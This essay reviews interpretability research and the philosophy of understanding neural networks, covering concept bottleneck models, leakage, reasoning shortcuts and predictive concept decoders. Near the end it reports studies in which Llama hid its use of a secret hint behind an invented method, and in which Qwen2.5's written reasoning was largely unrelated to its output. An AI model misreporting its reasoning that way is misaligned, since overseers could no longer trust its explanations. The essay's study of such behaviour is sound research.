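Physics has many better-known examples. We can deduce Mars's later position from Newton's laws, the masses of the sun and Mars, and Mars's present position and velocity. The premises have to be symbolic because they are sentences or formulas, but Mars doesn't have to contain symbols.

Smolensky expected that exact predictions of a neural network's behaviour would have to come from numerical equations about the activities of its units. A symbolic description would approximate these equations, roughly as classical mechanics approximates quantum mechanics. One task for the theory would be to work out where the approximation holds and why.

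But Smolensky also saw a difficulty with the comparison. Suppose a physicist were asked for the paths of 20 particular particles in a gas of 10,000, with 10,000 different masses and 500,000 different forces between them. The physicist would probably calculate some averages, as if all the particles were alike, and recommend a computer for anything more. Predicting what a trained network will do with a particular input is often a similar problem, because the differences between its weights matter. The success of physics therefore doesn't show that large trained networks have short continuous laws.

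Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found a short law that applies to some of their representations. It starts from how often words occur near each other in text. If months i and j occur with frequencies Pᵢ and Pⱼ, the assumption is that they occur together with frequency

Pᵢⱼ = Pᵢ Pⱼ g(d),

where d is the time between them and g is the same function for every pair. March and May are then related just as August and October are. Word embedding models, which give each word a single vector, learn vectors whose dot products approximately reproduce a measure of how much more often than chance two words occur together. When that measure depends only on d, it follows mathematically that, along suitable axes, the vector for month m has coordinates

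a₁ cos(2πm/12), a₁ sin(2πm/12), a₂ cos(4πm/12), a₂ sin(4πm/12), …

The first two coordinates place the months on a circle, and the later ones add ripples. For years in history, which don't repeat, a similar derivation gives a curve that doesn't close. If g has a particular, exponentially declining form, the sizes of the circle and ripples follow as well.

Karkada and colleagues found that the predictions agreed closely with word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and with the internal representations of a large language model. The circle remained even when they removed every sentence that mentioned two months together. They attribute this to the many other words whose use varies with the seasons, which still determine each month's place on the circle. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the proof to many other kinds of symmetry. For example, the symmetries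 of major and minor chords imply that chord embeddings will contain the circle of fifths.

This explanation has few premises and states the conditions under which it holds, and people can use it to deduce the geometry of words they have not examined. But that geometry only describes how a model represents the months, which isn't enough to deduce what the model will output. To deduce how it will complete "Five months after November is", we would also need a law about how later layers use the circle. If they rotated the vector for November by 150 degrees (five twelfths of a turn) and chose the nearest month, the answer would be April, and an error of less than 15 degrees in the rotation wouldn't change it. Such a model could be fully predictable on this task even though it adds by rotating points on a circle. Earlier research suggests that circles may help language models do this kind of arithmetic,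 but finding the circle doesn't establish that they use it this way.

### New cases without limit

A defender of Premise 2 can reply that these examples are too easy, because the total, the largest number and the position in the year each reduce the input to a few quantities. Language has no such limit, because we can keep adding clauses to a sentence indefinitely. For example, "The dog that chased the cat slept" can become "The dog that chased the cat that chased the rat slept". To deduce from a finite explanation how a network will answer "Who slept?" for all of these sentences, we need a rule we can reapply at each level. The rule seems to need parts that stay the same from one level to the next, and a network that keeps track of how they fit together.

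The reply is strong only for behaviour that depends on how the parts of the input are arranged. An unlimited number of cases does not create this need. The film-review classifier adds up word scores, so we can deduce its verdict on reviews of any length.

An explanation can be built from parts that aren't symbols. Newton's laws apply to any number of planets, because the same law of gravity holds for each pair and the forces can be added together. The planets are parts, and their arrangement matters, but they don't stand for anything. Gauderis and colleagues likewise divide a network into mechanisms that together produce its behaviour, without requiring any of them to process symbols.

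Dividing the network into mechanisms doesn't solve the problem for the sentences about the dog, though, because a mechanism that answers "Who slept?" still has to get the information from the activation vector. If the network used an unrelated vector for every arrangement, the explanation would need a separate premise for each one. The list of premises would be finite, because a network runs on numbers of finite precision and accepts texts of limited length, but it would be too long to be practical. Twenty animals in five positions already make 3.2 million arrangements. General roles, as in a tensor product, are the obvious way to avoid such a list, although nobody has proved that they are the only way.

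The defender can also argue that errors accumulate. If each level of a nested sentence adds a step that holds in 98% of cases, then after 50 levels the guaranteed minimum share of cases in which every step holds is zero. Long deductions need steps that almost never fail, or rounding that stops small errors from being passed on. This is a good reason to expect something close to discrete parts wherever a network reliably handles deep nesting. The argument makes Premise 2 plausible for long chains of processing that depend on arrangement, but it gives no reason to think that people need symbols to deduce when a classifier will output "zebra" or which of four numbers a small transformer will choose.

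## Networks built to compute their answers from concepts

Engineers can build a law into a network before training instead of looking for one in a finished network. The usual design is the concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020. One network turns the input into scores for a fixed list of concepts, and a second computes the answer from those scores alone. If the second network is simple enough, anyone who knows the scores can deduce the answer. Deducing the answer from the input also requires knowing which scores the first network will produce.

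### Concept bottlenecks

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) describes the general form of these networks. An encoder g turns an input x into concept scores, and a label predictor f turns the scores into an answer, so the output is f(g(x)). Training normally requires examples labelled with both the answer and the concepts, such as a bird's species and whether its wings are black. Engineers can train f on the true concept labels, on the scores from an already trained g, or together with g.

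Suppose f adds 3 points if an X-ray shows bone spurs and 2 if it shows a narrowed joint, and reports arthritis if the total is above 4. We can deduce that the model reports arthritis only when it has found both. We can also deduce that if a radiologist sees bone spurs that the encoder missed and sets that score to 1, the report will change only if the model has also found a narrowed joint. We can be certain of this because f receives nothing except the scores. We can't be as certain when we steer an ordinary network, because it may also represent the same concept elsewhere.

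### Rules for one case and rules for every case

In 2023 Barbiero and colleagues replaced f with the Deep Concept Reasoner, which builds a logical rule for each input. For every possible answer, small neural networks determine which concepts matter and whether each should be present or absent. For one picture, the rule for "zebra" might be "striped AND NOT spotted". The system then evaluates this rule on the concept scores, so the rule produces the answer.

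But the small networks that build the rule read a longer vector for each concept as well as its score, so two pictures with the same scores can get different rules. Nobody can tell which rule a new picture will get without running the model, so the deduction is valid for each case but can't predict the model's answer before it runs.

Later systems fixed the rules in advance. The Concept-based Memory Reasoner, which Debot and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns a limited set of rules and uses a neural network only to select one for each input. If every stored rule for "zebra" requires "striped", we can deduce that the model will never predict "zebra" when it detects no stripes.

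*Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (Perreault, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that learns one set of rules for all inputs. Each unit is an AND or an OR, and each weight lies between −1 and 1. For an AND unit, a weight of 1 means a concept must be present, −1 means it must be absent, and 0 means it is irrelevant. From finished tic-tac-toe boards labelled by whether X had won, the network recovered the rules of the game exactly. Anyone can use those rules to deduce how the network will classify any board. However, the network received the contents of each square as symbols, so it did not have to recognise an X in a picture.

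### Three conditions

*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) derives designs for networks that compute their answers from concepts. It starts from three assumptions about the user: they have a fixed vocabulary of concepts, can judge how far each one applies, and have limited time to reason.

| Condition | Requirement | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared meaning | Any change that makes an object redder to the user also raises the model's score for "red" | Deducing the scores from what one sees in the picture |
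| Dependence on concepts | Any change that leaves every concept score the same leaves the output the same | Deducing the answer from the scores |
| Manageable form | The function from scores to output belongs to a family that the user can reason about, such as linear functions | Carrying out the deduction, for instance with a rule that has a thousand parts |

Even a concept as simple as redness may not have a shared meaning. Barbiero and colleagues made copies of a handwritten digit in steadily stronger red and tested whether three vision-language models ranked them correctly. All three made many mistakes and mostly disagreed with one another. Two of them, Moondream2 and Qwen2, sometimes changed their judgement when the same two pictures swapped places. These errors matter because engineers often use such models to label concepts automatically. For Moondream2, matching each picture to the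 nearest of a series of reference pictures restored the correct order without retraining, so the model had the information but didn't use it correctly when answering.

Even a perfect ranking isn't enough for many deductions. Suppose a user calls an apple red if its redness is at least 0.5, while the model's rule for "red" requires at least 0.7. They rank all apples the same way, but an apple at 0.6 is red for the user and not for the model. Under the condition as stated, the user and the model would still share the same meaning of "red".

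Barbiero and colleagues measure dependence by comparing the small input changes that affect the output with those that affect the concepts. A score of 0 means that every small input change that affects the output also affects some concept, and 1 is the worst score. When they treated the written reasoning of the language model Qwen2.5 as its explanation, the score was above 0.8, so the text was largely unrelated to what determined the next word. For Steerling-8B, a language model built around concepts, about 500 of its 33,000 labelled concepts were enough to bring the score below 0.1.

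A low score means less when there are many concepts. If an input consists of three numbers and three concepts vary independently with them, the concepts determine the input, and therefore the output of any function of it. Five hundred concepts are also too many for a person to reason with. Barbiero and colleagues made Steerling's output depend on only 16 concepts by switching off the rest, but its predictions got worse.

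Engineers can train a network with a penalty for violating a condition, or choose an architecture that can't violate it. In controlled tests, networks trained with penalties met the conditions only approximately, and only on inputs like the training data. An architecture can guarantee dependence by computing the output from the concept scores alone, and a manageable form by making that computation linear. But all the concept-based models that Barbiero and colleagues compared relied on a penalty to achieve shared meaning. They propose building it in by finding a direction that ranks a set of labelled examples as the user did. This ensures agreement only on those examples, so for a new picture one still has to assume that the user's concept follows the same direction.

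### Leakage

A label predictor that receives only concept scores can still use information beyond the concepts themselves. Suppose the "striped" score is usually 0.9 for zebras and 0.8 for tigers. Both animals are striped, but the predictor could tell them apart by checking whether the score is above 0.85. Someone who reads both scores as "striped" could not deduce the model's answer. Correcting a tiger's score to 1 would even change the answer to "zebra". Researchers call it leakage when a concept's score carries information about the answer, or about other concepts, that the concept's true value does not.

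*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) measures both kinds of leakage by how much more information the scores carry than the true values do. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied measures like these to four designs. The extra information about the answer was 0.05 for a plain bottleneck and about 0.10 for two designs that represent concepts more richly. It was only 0.002 for the fourth design, but that model predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. So a model can have a leakage score near zero even when its concepts don't determine its answer.

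Other tests look for accuracy that the concepts can't account for. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) trains one simple classifier on predicted concepts and another on true ones, starting with the concepts least informative about the answer. If the classifier trained on predicted concepts does better, those predictions must contain extra information about the answer. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) finds no sign of leakage in its own design, but strong leakage in an earlier design that gets its concepts from pretrained models instead of human labels. As in the zebra example, the cause was a final step that extracts information about the class from continuous scores.

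Rounding every score to 0 or 1 would prevent f from using the difference between 0.8 and 0.9, but it can make the model much less accurate. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that leakage is often necessary because lists of concepts are rarely complete. No model can reliably recognise reptiles from a list that leaves out scales, unless it gets that information another way. In one experiment, models had to identify bird species with only 22 labelled concepts. A bottleneck with minimal leakage was right 47.6% of the time. A model with 500 additional unlabelled numbers was right 73.3% of the time, and recognised the 22 concepts about as well.

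Espinosa Zarlenga had also trained the leaky model to give the right answer when someone replaced its concept scores with the true values, so correcting its concepts improved its answers. On average, 4.31 of the five inputs with the largest weights for each species were the same as in the model with minimal leakage. Two copies of the minimal-leakage model trained from different starting points shared an average of 4.45.

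This is a good reason to use leaky models, but it doesn't let us deduce their answers from the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that with an incomplete list of concepts, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. An incomplete list does limit how often such a model is right, but we can still deduce what it will answer. If f receives only yes-or-no values for the 22 concepts, those values determine every answer, including the wrong ones. In the leaky model, two birds with the same 22 values can get different answers because of the other 500 numbers.

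Barbiero and colleagues tried to get the benefits of both designs in small language models trained on simple stories. When the models used only concepts, their perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word) was more than ten times that of an ordinary model. Adding a second route from input to output closed most of the gap. They designed this route so that it could not affect how the concept part learns, and trained the whole model to respond to changes in concepts as the concept part would alone. For example, if setting "round" to 0 lowers the score for "apple" by 0.5 in the concept part, it should lower that score by the same amount in the whole model.

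If that holds exactly, we can deduce the change in the score, but not whether the answer will change. Suppose the other answers' scores stay the same. "Apple" then falls behind if it was ahead by 0.3, but stays in front if the second route had put it ahead by 2. The trade-off between accuracy and interpretability therefore remains for deducing answers, although Barbiero and colleagues conclude that it is an artefact of how people design models. The concepts don't fix the output while the second route is on, and turning it off returned perplexity to roughly the level of the plain bottleneck.

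### Right answers from the wrong concepts

Leakage affects how the model gets from concepts to answers. Even a model that has no leakage and follows the right rule exactly can have the wrong concepts. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) calls this a reasoning shortcut. It mainly affects models for which people supply the rule in advance and label only the answers, which takes less work than labelling every concept.

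In the main example, a car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. A model might swap the two concepts, so that its "red light" score responds to pedestrians and its "pedestrian" score responds to red lights.

| Scene | Concepts the model reports | Answer | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Go (right) | Right |
| Red light only | Pedestrian | Stop (right) | Wrong |
| Pedestrian only | Red light | Stop (right) | Wrong |
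| Both | Both | Stop (right) | Right |

The model always answers correctly, but its explanation is wrong whenever there is a pedestrian or a red light but not both. Its answers depend only on its concepts, and anyone can use its rule, so it fails only the condition of shared meaning. The mistake becomes dangerous if someone reuses the concepts in an ambulance, which may pass a red light in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians. The model would drive on when there is a pedestrian and no red light. A formal proof that it always stops when it detects a pedestrian would not prevent this, because the proof would be about the score called "pedestrian", which responds to red lights.

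More examples of the same kind can't correct the swap, because the swapped model already fits all of them. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme case. A model is given three pictures of digits, and the only requirement is that the first two digits add up to the third. The model can satisfy this by reading every picture as 0.

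### When training data rule shortcuts out

Marconato and colleagues count the shortcuts by listing every way to assign a reported combination of concepts to each true combination. They count the assignments that give the right answer for all the true combinations in the training data, then subtract one for the correct assignment. In the driving example, "neither" is the only combination that leads to "go", so the model must report it correctly. The model can report each of the other three combinations as any of those three, because they all lead to "stop". That gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 assignments, of which 26 are shortcuts, even if the training data include every kind of scene.

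They also give a theorem for when a model must learn the right concepts. It assumes that each input determines its true concepts, that each combination of concepts determines one answer, and that the model can't gain confidence by dividing its probability between combinations that lead to different answers. Under these assumptions, if the count of shortcuts is zero, any model that fits the answers as well as possible has the correct concepts for the kinds of input in the training data. The theorem also assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit, so a real model with high accuracy meets its conditions only approximately.

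Training the driving model on the ambulance's rule as well would remove some of the shortcuts, provided the model is told which scenes are emergencies and recognises the two concepts in the same way under both rules. "Red light only" would then be the only combination that requires stopping normally and going in an emergency, so the model would have to identify it correctly, and the swap would no longer be possible. But "pedestrian only" and "both" lead to "stop" under either rule, so the model could still identify each of them as either one. That gives four possible assignments, three of which are shortcuts. Removing those would take labels for red lights in scenes with pedestrians, or another task in which the difference between the two combinations matters.

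Changing the architecture can also remove shortcuts. Suppose a model sees two pictures, each showing a 0 or a 1, and must answer "yes" if exactly one of them is a 1. If it can read the pair in any way, there are 15 shortcuts. If it has to read each picture separately with the same detector, the only shortcut left is to read every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0. A single correctly labelled digit rules that out. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) uses this kind of remedy, with one labelled picture for each digit.

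Other remedies expose the ambiguity without removing it. Marconato and colleagues describe models that spread probability over several shortcuts. When shown a pedestrian, such a model might give "red light" and "pedestrian" equal probability while still predicting "stop" with certainty. Users can tell from the uncertainty about the concepts that they shouldn't trust the explanation.

Remedies have been less successful when the model has to learn the rule as well as the concepts. In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) derived conditions under which the learned concepts and rule would both be correct. In their experiments, existing methods often failed to meet these conditions, even with several remedies combined. Marconato and colleagues consider finding effective remedies that need few labels an open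 problem.

### Searching for inputs that break a rule

A single counterexample refutes a rule about concepts that is supposed to hold for every input. *Attack logics, not outputs* (Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues, 2026) searches for counterexamples to rules such as "if a sign is red and octagonal, it is a stop sign". It uses ordinary trained networks with a linear probe for each concept, not bottleneck models. The method combines the scores into one number for how well the network satisfies the rule, taking the lower of the scores for "red" and "octagonal" as the score for "red and octagonal". It then makes small changes to the picture to reduce this number.

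The search lowered compliance with the rules much more than a standard attack, which only tries to make the network give a wrong answer. A counterexample may arise because the network failed to recognise a red octagon as a stop sign, or because a probe wrongly detected red or an octagonal shape. Either way, the counterexample shows that the rule cannot be relied on to predict the answer from the concept scores.

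Dankworth and colleagues also retrained networks on the pictures they found. In one test, they had added a small coloured rectangle to traffic-sign pictures, with a different one for each class, so that networks could learn the rectangle instead of the sign. The table gives each network's F1 score, a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, on unattacked pictures.

| Network | No retraining | Retrained on standard attacks | Retrained on rule violations |
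|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 0.522 | 0.965 | 0.965 |
| M3 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| ResNet-8 | 0.296 | 0.861 | 0.881 |
| Vision transformer | 0.132 | 0.926 | 0.939 |
| VGG-16 | 0.689 | 0.988 | 0.993 |

Retraining on attacks of either kind produced nearly all of the improvement. Rule violations added at most 0.02, which for ResNet-8 is less than the variation between runs. They made a bigger difference for a language model that detects security flaws in code. Its F1 score was 0.569 before retraining, 0.423 after retraining on standard attacks, and 0.587 after retraining on violations of a rule about memory safety.

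Failing to find a counterexample is weak evidence that a network uses a rule. As Dankworth and colleagues point out, a network whose probes never output "red" satisfies every rule that begins "if a sign is red". Such a network could still rely entirely on the coloured rectangles.

### The part that remains statistical

In a bottleneck with yes-or-no concepts and a fixed rule, the step from concepts to answer is a strict deduction, even for combinations nobody has run. With ten concepts, people can check all 1,024 combinations, whereas a picture of only 100 black or white pixels has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible versions. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) use this difference in *Foundations of Interpretable Models* to argue that concepts make it feasible to verify that a user's reasoning and a model's lead to the same answer.

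Whether these models are counterexamples to Premise 2, that such deduction requires symbols, depends on what counts as a symbol. Yes-or-no scores are discrete and reusable, but rearranging "red light, no pedestrian" doesn't change its meaning. If the arrangement of symbols must affect their meaning, these models are counterexamples to Premise 2. If not, they are consistent with Premise 2 but contradict Premise 3, because they are trained networks that contain symbols. A bottleneck that computes its answer as a weighted sum of continuous scores is a counterexample to Premise 2 even under the looser definition, since its scores aren't discrete.

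A trained encoder maps the picture to the concepts, a step neither definition covers. The evidence about the encoder consists of error rates, as it does for the neuron labels in Concept Induction. Marra and colleagues similarly point out that an explanation can be faithful to the symbolic step without explaining how the neural part produced its symbols.

Defenders of these models can reply that the uncertainty is confined to the concept predictions, which people can test. Suppose a model has five concepts and gets each one right for 99% of the pictures it will be given. All five are then right for at least 95% of those pictures, and for these the rule determines the model's answer. Testing concepts also catches mistakes that testing answers can't. The car that swaps red lights and pedestrians never gives a wrong answer in training, but checking its concepts on one picture of a pedestrian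 on an empty road would reveal the swap.

The reply is strong for models without leakage, as long as the test pictures are like the pictures the model will be used on later. But the tests need pictures with labelled concepts, and the models were trained on answers alone to avoid having to label concepts.

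## Whether understanding requires deduction

A concept bottleneck with a fixed rule lets its user deduce the answer from the concepts, but the user has only error rates for the step from picture to concepts. Most findings about ordinary networks are also rates. Premise 1 holds that an explanation gives substantive understanding only when one can deduce new behaviour from it. If that is right, these findings do not give substantive understanding, however accurate they are.

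### The case for Premise 1

The best argument for the premise starts from the fact that an explanation can be wrong about a new case only if it implies something about that case. Suppose someone has watched a classifier label 1,000 pictures and explains the results in terms of stripes. If the explanation implies nothing about later pictures, it is compatible with any labels the classifier gives them. The same is true of a list of the first 1,000 labels, so the classifier's later behaviour couldn't show that the explanation is better than the list.

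This is a good argument against explanations with no consequences for new cases. But an explanation can have such consequences without implying what the network will do in any particular case. Suppose the explanation is that the classifier has a 90% chance of calling any striped animal a zebra, independently of the others. This doesn't imply how it will label the next striped animal. But the chance that it will label 70 or fewer of the next 100 striped animals as zebras is less than one in a million, so seeing that happen would be an excellent reason to reject the explanation.

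Such an explanation can also be measurably better than a list of answers. If both answers are equally common, recording 1,000 yes-or-no answers takes 1,000 bits. A rule that takes 200 bits to write down and is right 90% of the time leaves 100 exceptions, which take about 470 more bits to identify, for a total of 670. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) uses this kind of total to distinguish understanding from memorisation. The rule also has to keep working on new data, because a rule can achieve a low total by compressing chance patterns in one sample.

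A defender of Premise 1 can reply that in the example we do deduce that a result of 70 or fewer is very improbable. But if that counts as deduction, then any explanation that includes a rate would support deduction, including the neuron labels from Concept Induction. Since we can measure a rate without finding symbols in a network, Premise 1 would be true but Premise 2 would be false.

### Understanding a network and understanding the world

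Philosophers who have written about this don't all mean the same thing by "understanding". Premise 1 is about people who want to understand a network. Some philosophers ask instead whether people can use a network to understand the world, or whether the network itself understands anything.

It is possible to gain one kind of understanding from a network without gaining the others. AlphaFold2 predicts the structure of proteins from their amino acid sequences, and biologists have learned a great deal about proteins from its predictions, but not why proteins fold as they do or how AlphaFold2 arrives at its answers. *Put it to the Test* (Boge and Mosig, 2025) gives an example from physics, in which Chang and colleagues removed the information about a particle's mass from the data. The experiment showed which facts about the collisions the network had exploited, but not how the network stored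 or used them. Conversely, research on how networks learn to generalise can explain the learning without revealing what a particular network has found.

### Explanations that can fail a test

Boge and Mosig think that any explanation produced with these methods should be testable. They follow Heather Douglas, who holds that a scientific explanation need not be a prediction but must make testable predictions available. The explanation must therefore be precise enough to specify which results would lead people to reject it. They draw a warning from evolutionary biology, where someone who tries hard enough can always invent a use for a trait. It is about as easy to invent a reason why a classifier attended to one corner of a picture.

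The predictions need not be certain. Boge and Mosig describe testing as a competition between explanations that all fit the old evidence, in which a new result is very likely on one and very unlikely on another. Suppose a classifier recognises zebras either by their stripes or by the grass behind them, and the two explanations seem equally plausible. We show it a zebra on snow. If it relies on stripes, the chance of "zebra" is 95%, and if it relies on grass, 5%. Should it answer "zebra", the probability of the stripes explanation rises from 50% to 95%. Boge and Mosig use a measure of how well an explanation H accounts for a result R:

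[P(H | R) − P(H | not R)] / [P(H | R) + P(H | not R)].

The value here is (0.95 − 0.05) / (0.95 + 0.05) = 0.9, out of a maximum of 1. The test is therefore nearly decisive, although nobody could have deduced the classifier's answer from either explanation.

They are mainly interested in explanations of the world, and held-out data are often not enough to test these. If a network finds a pattern in images of tumours, the pattern may come from a peculiarity that all the images share, and only a new experiment on tumours can rule that out. Explanations of the network itself are easier to test, because anyone who has the network can run it on a picture for which competing explanations predict different outputs.

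### Success in use

Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, measures understanding of the network by what people can do. Someone who understands a system can work out what it would do if things were different, and perhaps repair, improve or game it. Páez quotes Petri Ylikoski, who calls understanding "a behavioral concept" because we judge it by performance rather than by guessing what is in someone's head.

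On this view, an explanation doesn't have to be true. Páez recommends surrogate models, such as short decision trees that roughly reproduce a network's outputs, and asks only that they be true enough for the purpose. Páez relies partly on Cynthia Rudin's argument that a completely faithful explanation would be identical to the original model, so every usable explanation must be wrong somewhere. That doesn't follow if the explanation states which inputs it covers. For example, the law about the total of two inputs is exact for non-negative inputs and much simpler than the network it describes.

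Páez's standard has the advantage that researchers can test whether people meet it, but the results have been poor. Alqaraawi and colleagues showed people heat maps of the parts of a picture that had influenced a network, and found that the maps helped them very little in predicting its output for new pictures. Van der Waa and colleagues tested whether people could identify the factor behind a system's advice and predict its advice in new situations. Compared with no explanation, examples of how the advice would have changed in other circumstances improved neither ability, while rules helped people identify the factor but not predict new advice. People given rules could correctly explain the cases they had seen but were no better at predicting new ones, which is what worries defenders of Premise 1. Such tests are also rare. Only 36 of 117 papers evaluating explanations based on changed circumstances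 included studies with users.

### Having the explanation in hand

Success in use may come from experience alone. A farmer can be good at predicting rain without being able to explain it, and many philosophers would say that the farmer doesn't understand why it rains. Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, combines several theories into five conditions for understanding why something happened:

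1. The person has an explanation, which is an argument that leads to what happened, includes something like a law, cause or mechanism, and leaves out irrelevant information.
2. The explanation is correct, at least in its central respects.
3. The person accepts it.
4. The person can draw inferences from it, including inferences about similar cases.
5. The person has good reason to accept it.

Even these conditions don't require strict deduction. Beisbart allows the argument to be non-deductive. The inferential abilities Beisbart requires come partly from a list by Alison Hills, where concluding that something is *probably* so is enough.

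Beisbart asks whether networks help people understand the world. Suppose a scientist trains a network to forecast the weather, and it correctly predicts a thunderstorm. We can write its forecast as a valid deduction: the input describes today's weather, the weather develops as the network's function specifies, and therefore there will be a thunderstorm. But the scientist doesn't know whether that function contains any law or cause, so she has no explanation to accept or reason with.

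If a scientist runs a weather-forecasting network many times, she may learn to anticipate its forecasts. Beisbart would say she has some "objectual" understanding, a grasp of how things in a domain are connected, but does not understand why a particular storm occurred. If she lets the network draw the inferences for her, only the "coupled system" of scientist and network can do what understanding requires. The same distinctions apply to explaining a network's output.

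### Understanding without words

Freeborn gives less weight to having an explanation one can state. Freeborn's account is meant mainly for networks that model the world, but it covers any agent, so we can also apply it to a person who models a network. An agent has *systematic understanding* of some property of a target to the extent that:

- the agent contains an adequate model of part of the target;
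- the model tracks the property without memorising it;
- stable links connect the terms of the model with the target;
- the agent can use the model to derive the property, at least approximately.

This kind of understanding comes in degrees. Tycho Brahe could predict Mars's positions by interpolating between his observations. Johannes Kepler could derive them from an ellipse, and Newton could derive the ellipse from a law of force. Freeborn credits all three with some understanding, Kepler with more than Brahe and Newton with the most.

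The derivation need not be in symbols. A physicist catching a ball adjusts to its path in a fraction of a second without solving equations, presumably by using an internal model of how balls move. Freeborn calls this tacit understanding. Scientists prefer symbolic models, partly because other people can inspect, criticise and extend them, whereas the physicist can't share the skill of catching in this way. That is a good reason to put explanations of networks into symbols, but it is irrelevant to whether the networks themselves must contain symbols.

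Freeborn suspects that the networks' own understanding is usually "fractured", made up of many fragments that each work in a limited area rather than a few reusable principles. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* similarly argues that networks can form concepts and discover principles, but differ radically from people because they run parallel mechanisms. If so, a correct explanation of a network may be long and untidy.

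One response is to ask for more systematic networks. Queloz (2025), in *Explainability Through Systematicity*, argues that explainability is only one part of a broader ideal of systematicity. In *Beyond Interpretability and Explainability*, Queloz adds that the people who use AI need it to be systematic in a more demanding sense than Fodor and Pylyshyn's, which was about combining parts. For example, a model that can handle both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" might still give contradictory answers. Queloz thinks that neural networks only appear to conflict with Fodor and Pylyshyn's kind of systematicity, but that the more demanding kind remains a challenge. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, disagree about Fodor and Pylyshyn's kind. They tested a model that Lake and Baroni had trained to generalise systematically, and found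 that it struggled with rules even slightly different from those in its training.

According to Queloz, how systematic a model needs to be depends on why we want it to be systematic. A model that followed a few consistent principles would be easier to make deductions about. We might want models to be systematic for that reason, but we can understand one that isn't. If a network is a patchwork, someone who knows the patches understands it better than someone who has an elegant principle that the network doesn't follow.

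### Prediction without deduction

*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tries to explain Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model, by having a second model make the predictions. An encoder reads one of Llama's layers and, for each word fragment, keeps only the 16 most active concepts from a dictionary of 32,768. A decoder, an adapted copy of Llama, receives these concepts and a question in English about the model. The encoder never sees the question, so it has to select concepts useful for many different questions.

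Huang and colleagues first trained the encoder and decoder together on web text. The encoder processed Llama's activations for part of a passage, and the decoder predicted the text that followed. They then trained the decoder alone to answer questions about what Llama assumes about its users, such as whether they are married. They mainly compared their system with LatentQA, a similar decoder that takes the full activation vectors as input instead of a short list of concepts.

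| Task | Result with 16 concepts | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Say what Llama assumes about a user's age or gender, which were not among the training questions | About as accurate as LatentQA | Much worse when the concepts came from a sparse autoencoder trained separately |
| Recognise that a disguised request will get a harmful answer | 50% for one type of disguise | Under 30% for every other method; for another type, removing the limit on concepts more than tripled success |
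| Reveal that Llama used a secret hint to answer a question about prime numbers | Some success, but only after long training | Best without the limit, closely followed by LatentQA; Llama itself tended to invent a clever method |
| Name a concept that researchers had added to Llama's activations | Often named a directly relevant concept | Much better than LatentQA or asking Llama |

The 50% is somewhat inflated, because Huang and colleagues tried three wordings of the question and kept the best one for each method and disguise. Still, the decoder described what Llama was about to do much better than Llama did, and nobody deduced the decoder's answers. They come from a model with billions of weights, so a person can't derive them from the list of concepts.

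It is much less clear that the person reading the answers understands Llama. In one example, a system message implied that the user was male, and the relevant concepts on the list were described as the names "Jeff" and "Luis". A reader might guess from these that Llama represented the user as male. But the decoder has more information than the reader, because it receives vectors and strengths, which can carry information that the descriptions leave out, much as scores do in a leaky concept bottleneck. Huang and colleagues describe the decoder as a very rough stand-in for a human, and argue that an assistant that succeeds at such tasks must have learned something true about the model's internals. That may be right about the assistant, but to find out whether people understand the model, one would have to give them the descriptions and see what they could predict, as Páez's standard requires.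 Until then, the person and the decoder seem best described as what Beisbart calls a "coupled system", which can do things the person can't do alone.

The concepts do let people check the decoder's answers. When Llama refuses harmful requests, it usually cites the user's safety. But when Huang and colleagues asked the decoder whether Llama was more concerned about the user or itself, the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. For 48 of 50 requests, one of the most active concepts had a description that mentioned legal contexts. But the description also mentioned full stops, so we can't conclude much from this without knowing how often the concept is active for harmless requests.

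A second case is more convincing. Llama often answers that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. When asked what Llama was thinking about, the decoder mentioned times and dates about 30% of the time, and date-related concepts were among the most active for over 90% of these questions. Meng and colleagues had already found that suppressing date-related neurons corrects the mistake. Together these findings provide an explanation with testable consequences. For instance, the mistake should be more common for numbers that could be dates than for pairs like 9.70 and 9.8, though nobody can deduce Llama's answer to any one question.

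### Effects without a translation

The concepts in these examples at least have names. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) asks what researchers should do if a model uses distinctions for which people have no concept, and proposes studying such representations without translating them. Researchers would look for an internal structure that they can find reliably in many contexts and that changes the model's behaviour when they intervene on it, even though no proposed label fits it well. They could then record which inputs trigger it, which representations are close to it, and what happens when they strengthen or suppress it.

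They imagine, for example, a feature that is active for a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, and a late branch in a computer program that changes the result. "Violated expectation" roughly covers all three, but the model might be tracking something more specific.

Pierucci and colleagues argue mathematically that such features could exist. If a network has N possible internal states, there are 2ᴺ ways to divide them into two groups. For 300 states, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so people could never describe more than a tiny fraction. Most possible distinctions therefore have no short description, but it doesn't follow that any network uses one of them. Training on human text should favour the distinctions people make. Pierucci and colleagues agree that the question is empirical, and their examples are hypothetical. They also point out that most methods start from human labels, so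 repeatedly finding familiar concepts is weak evidence that there are no others.

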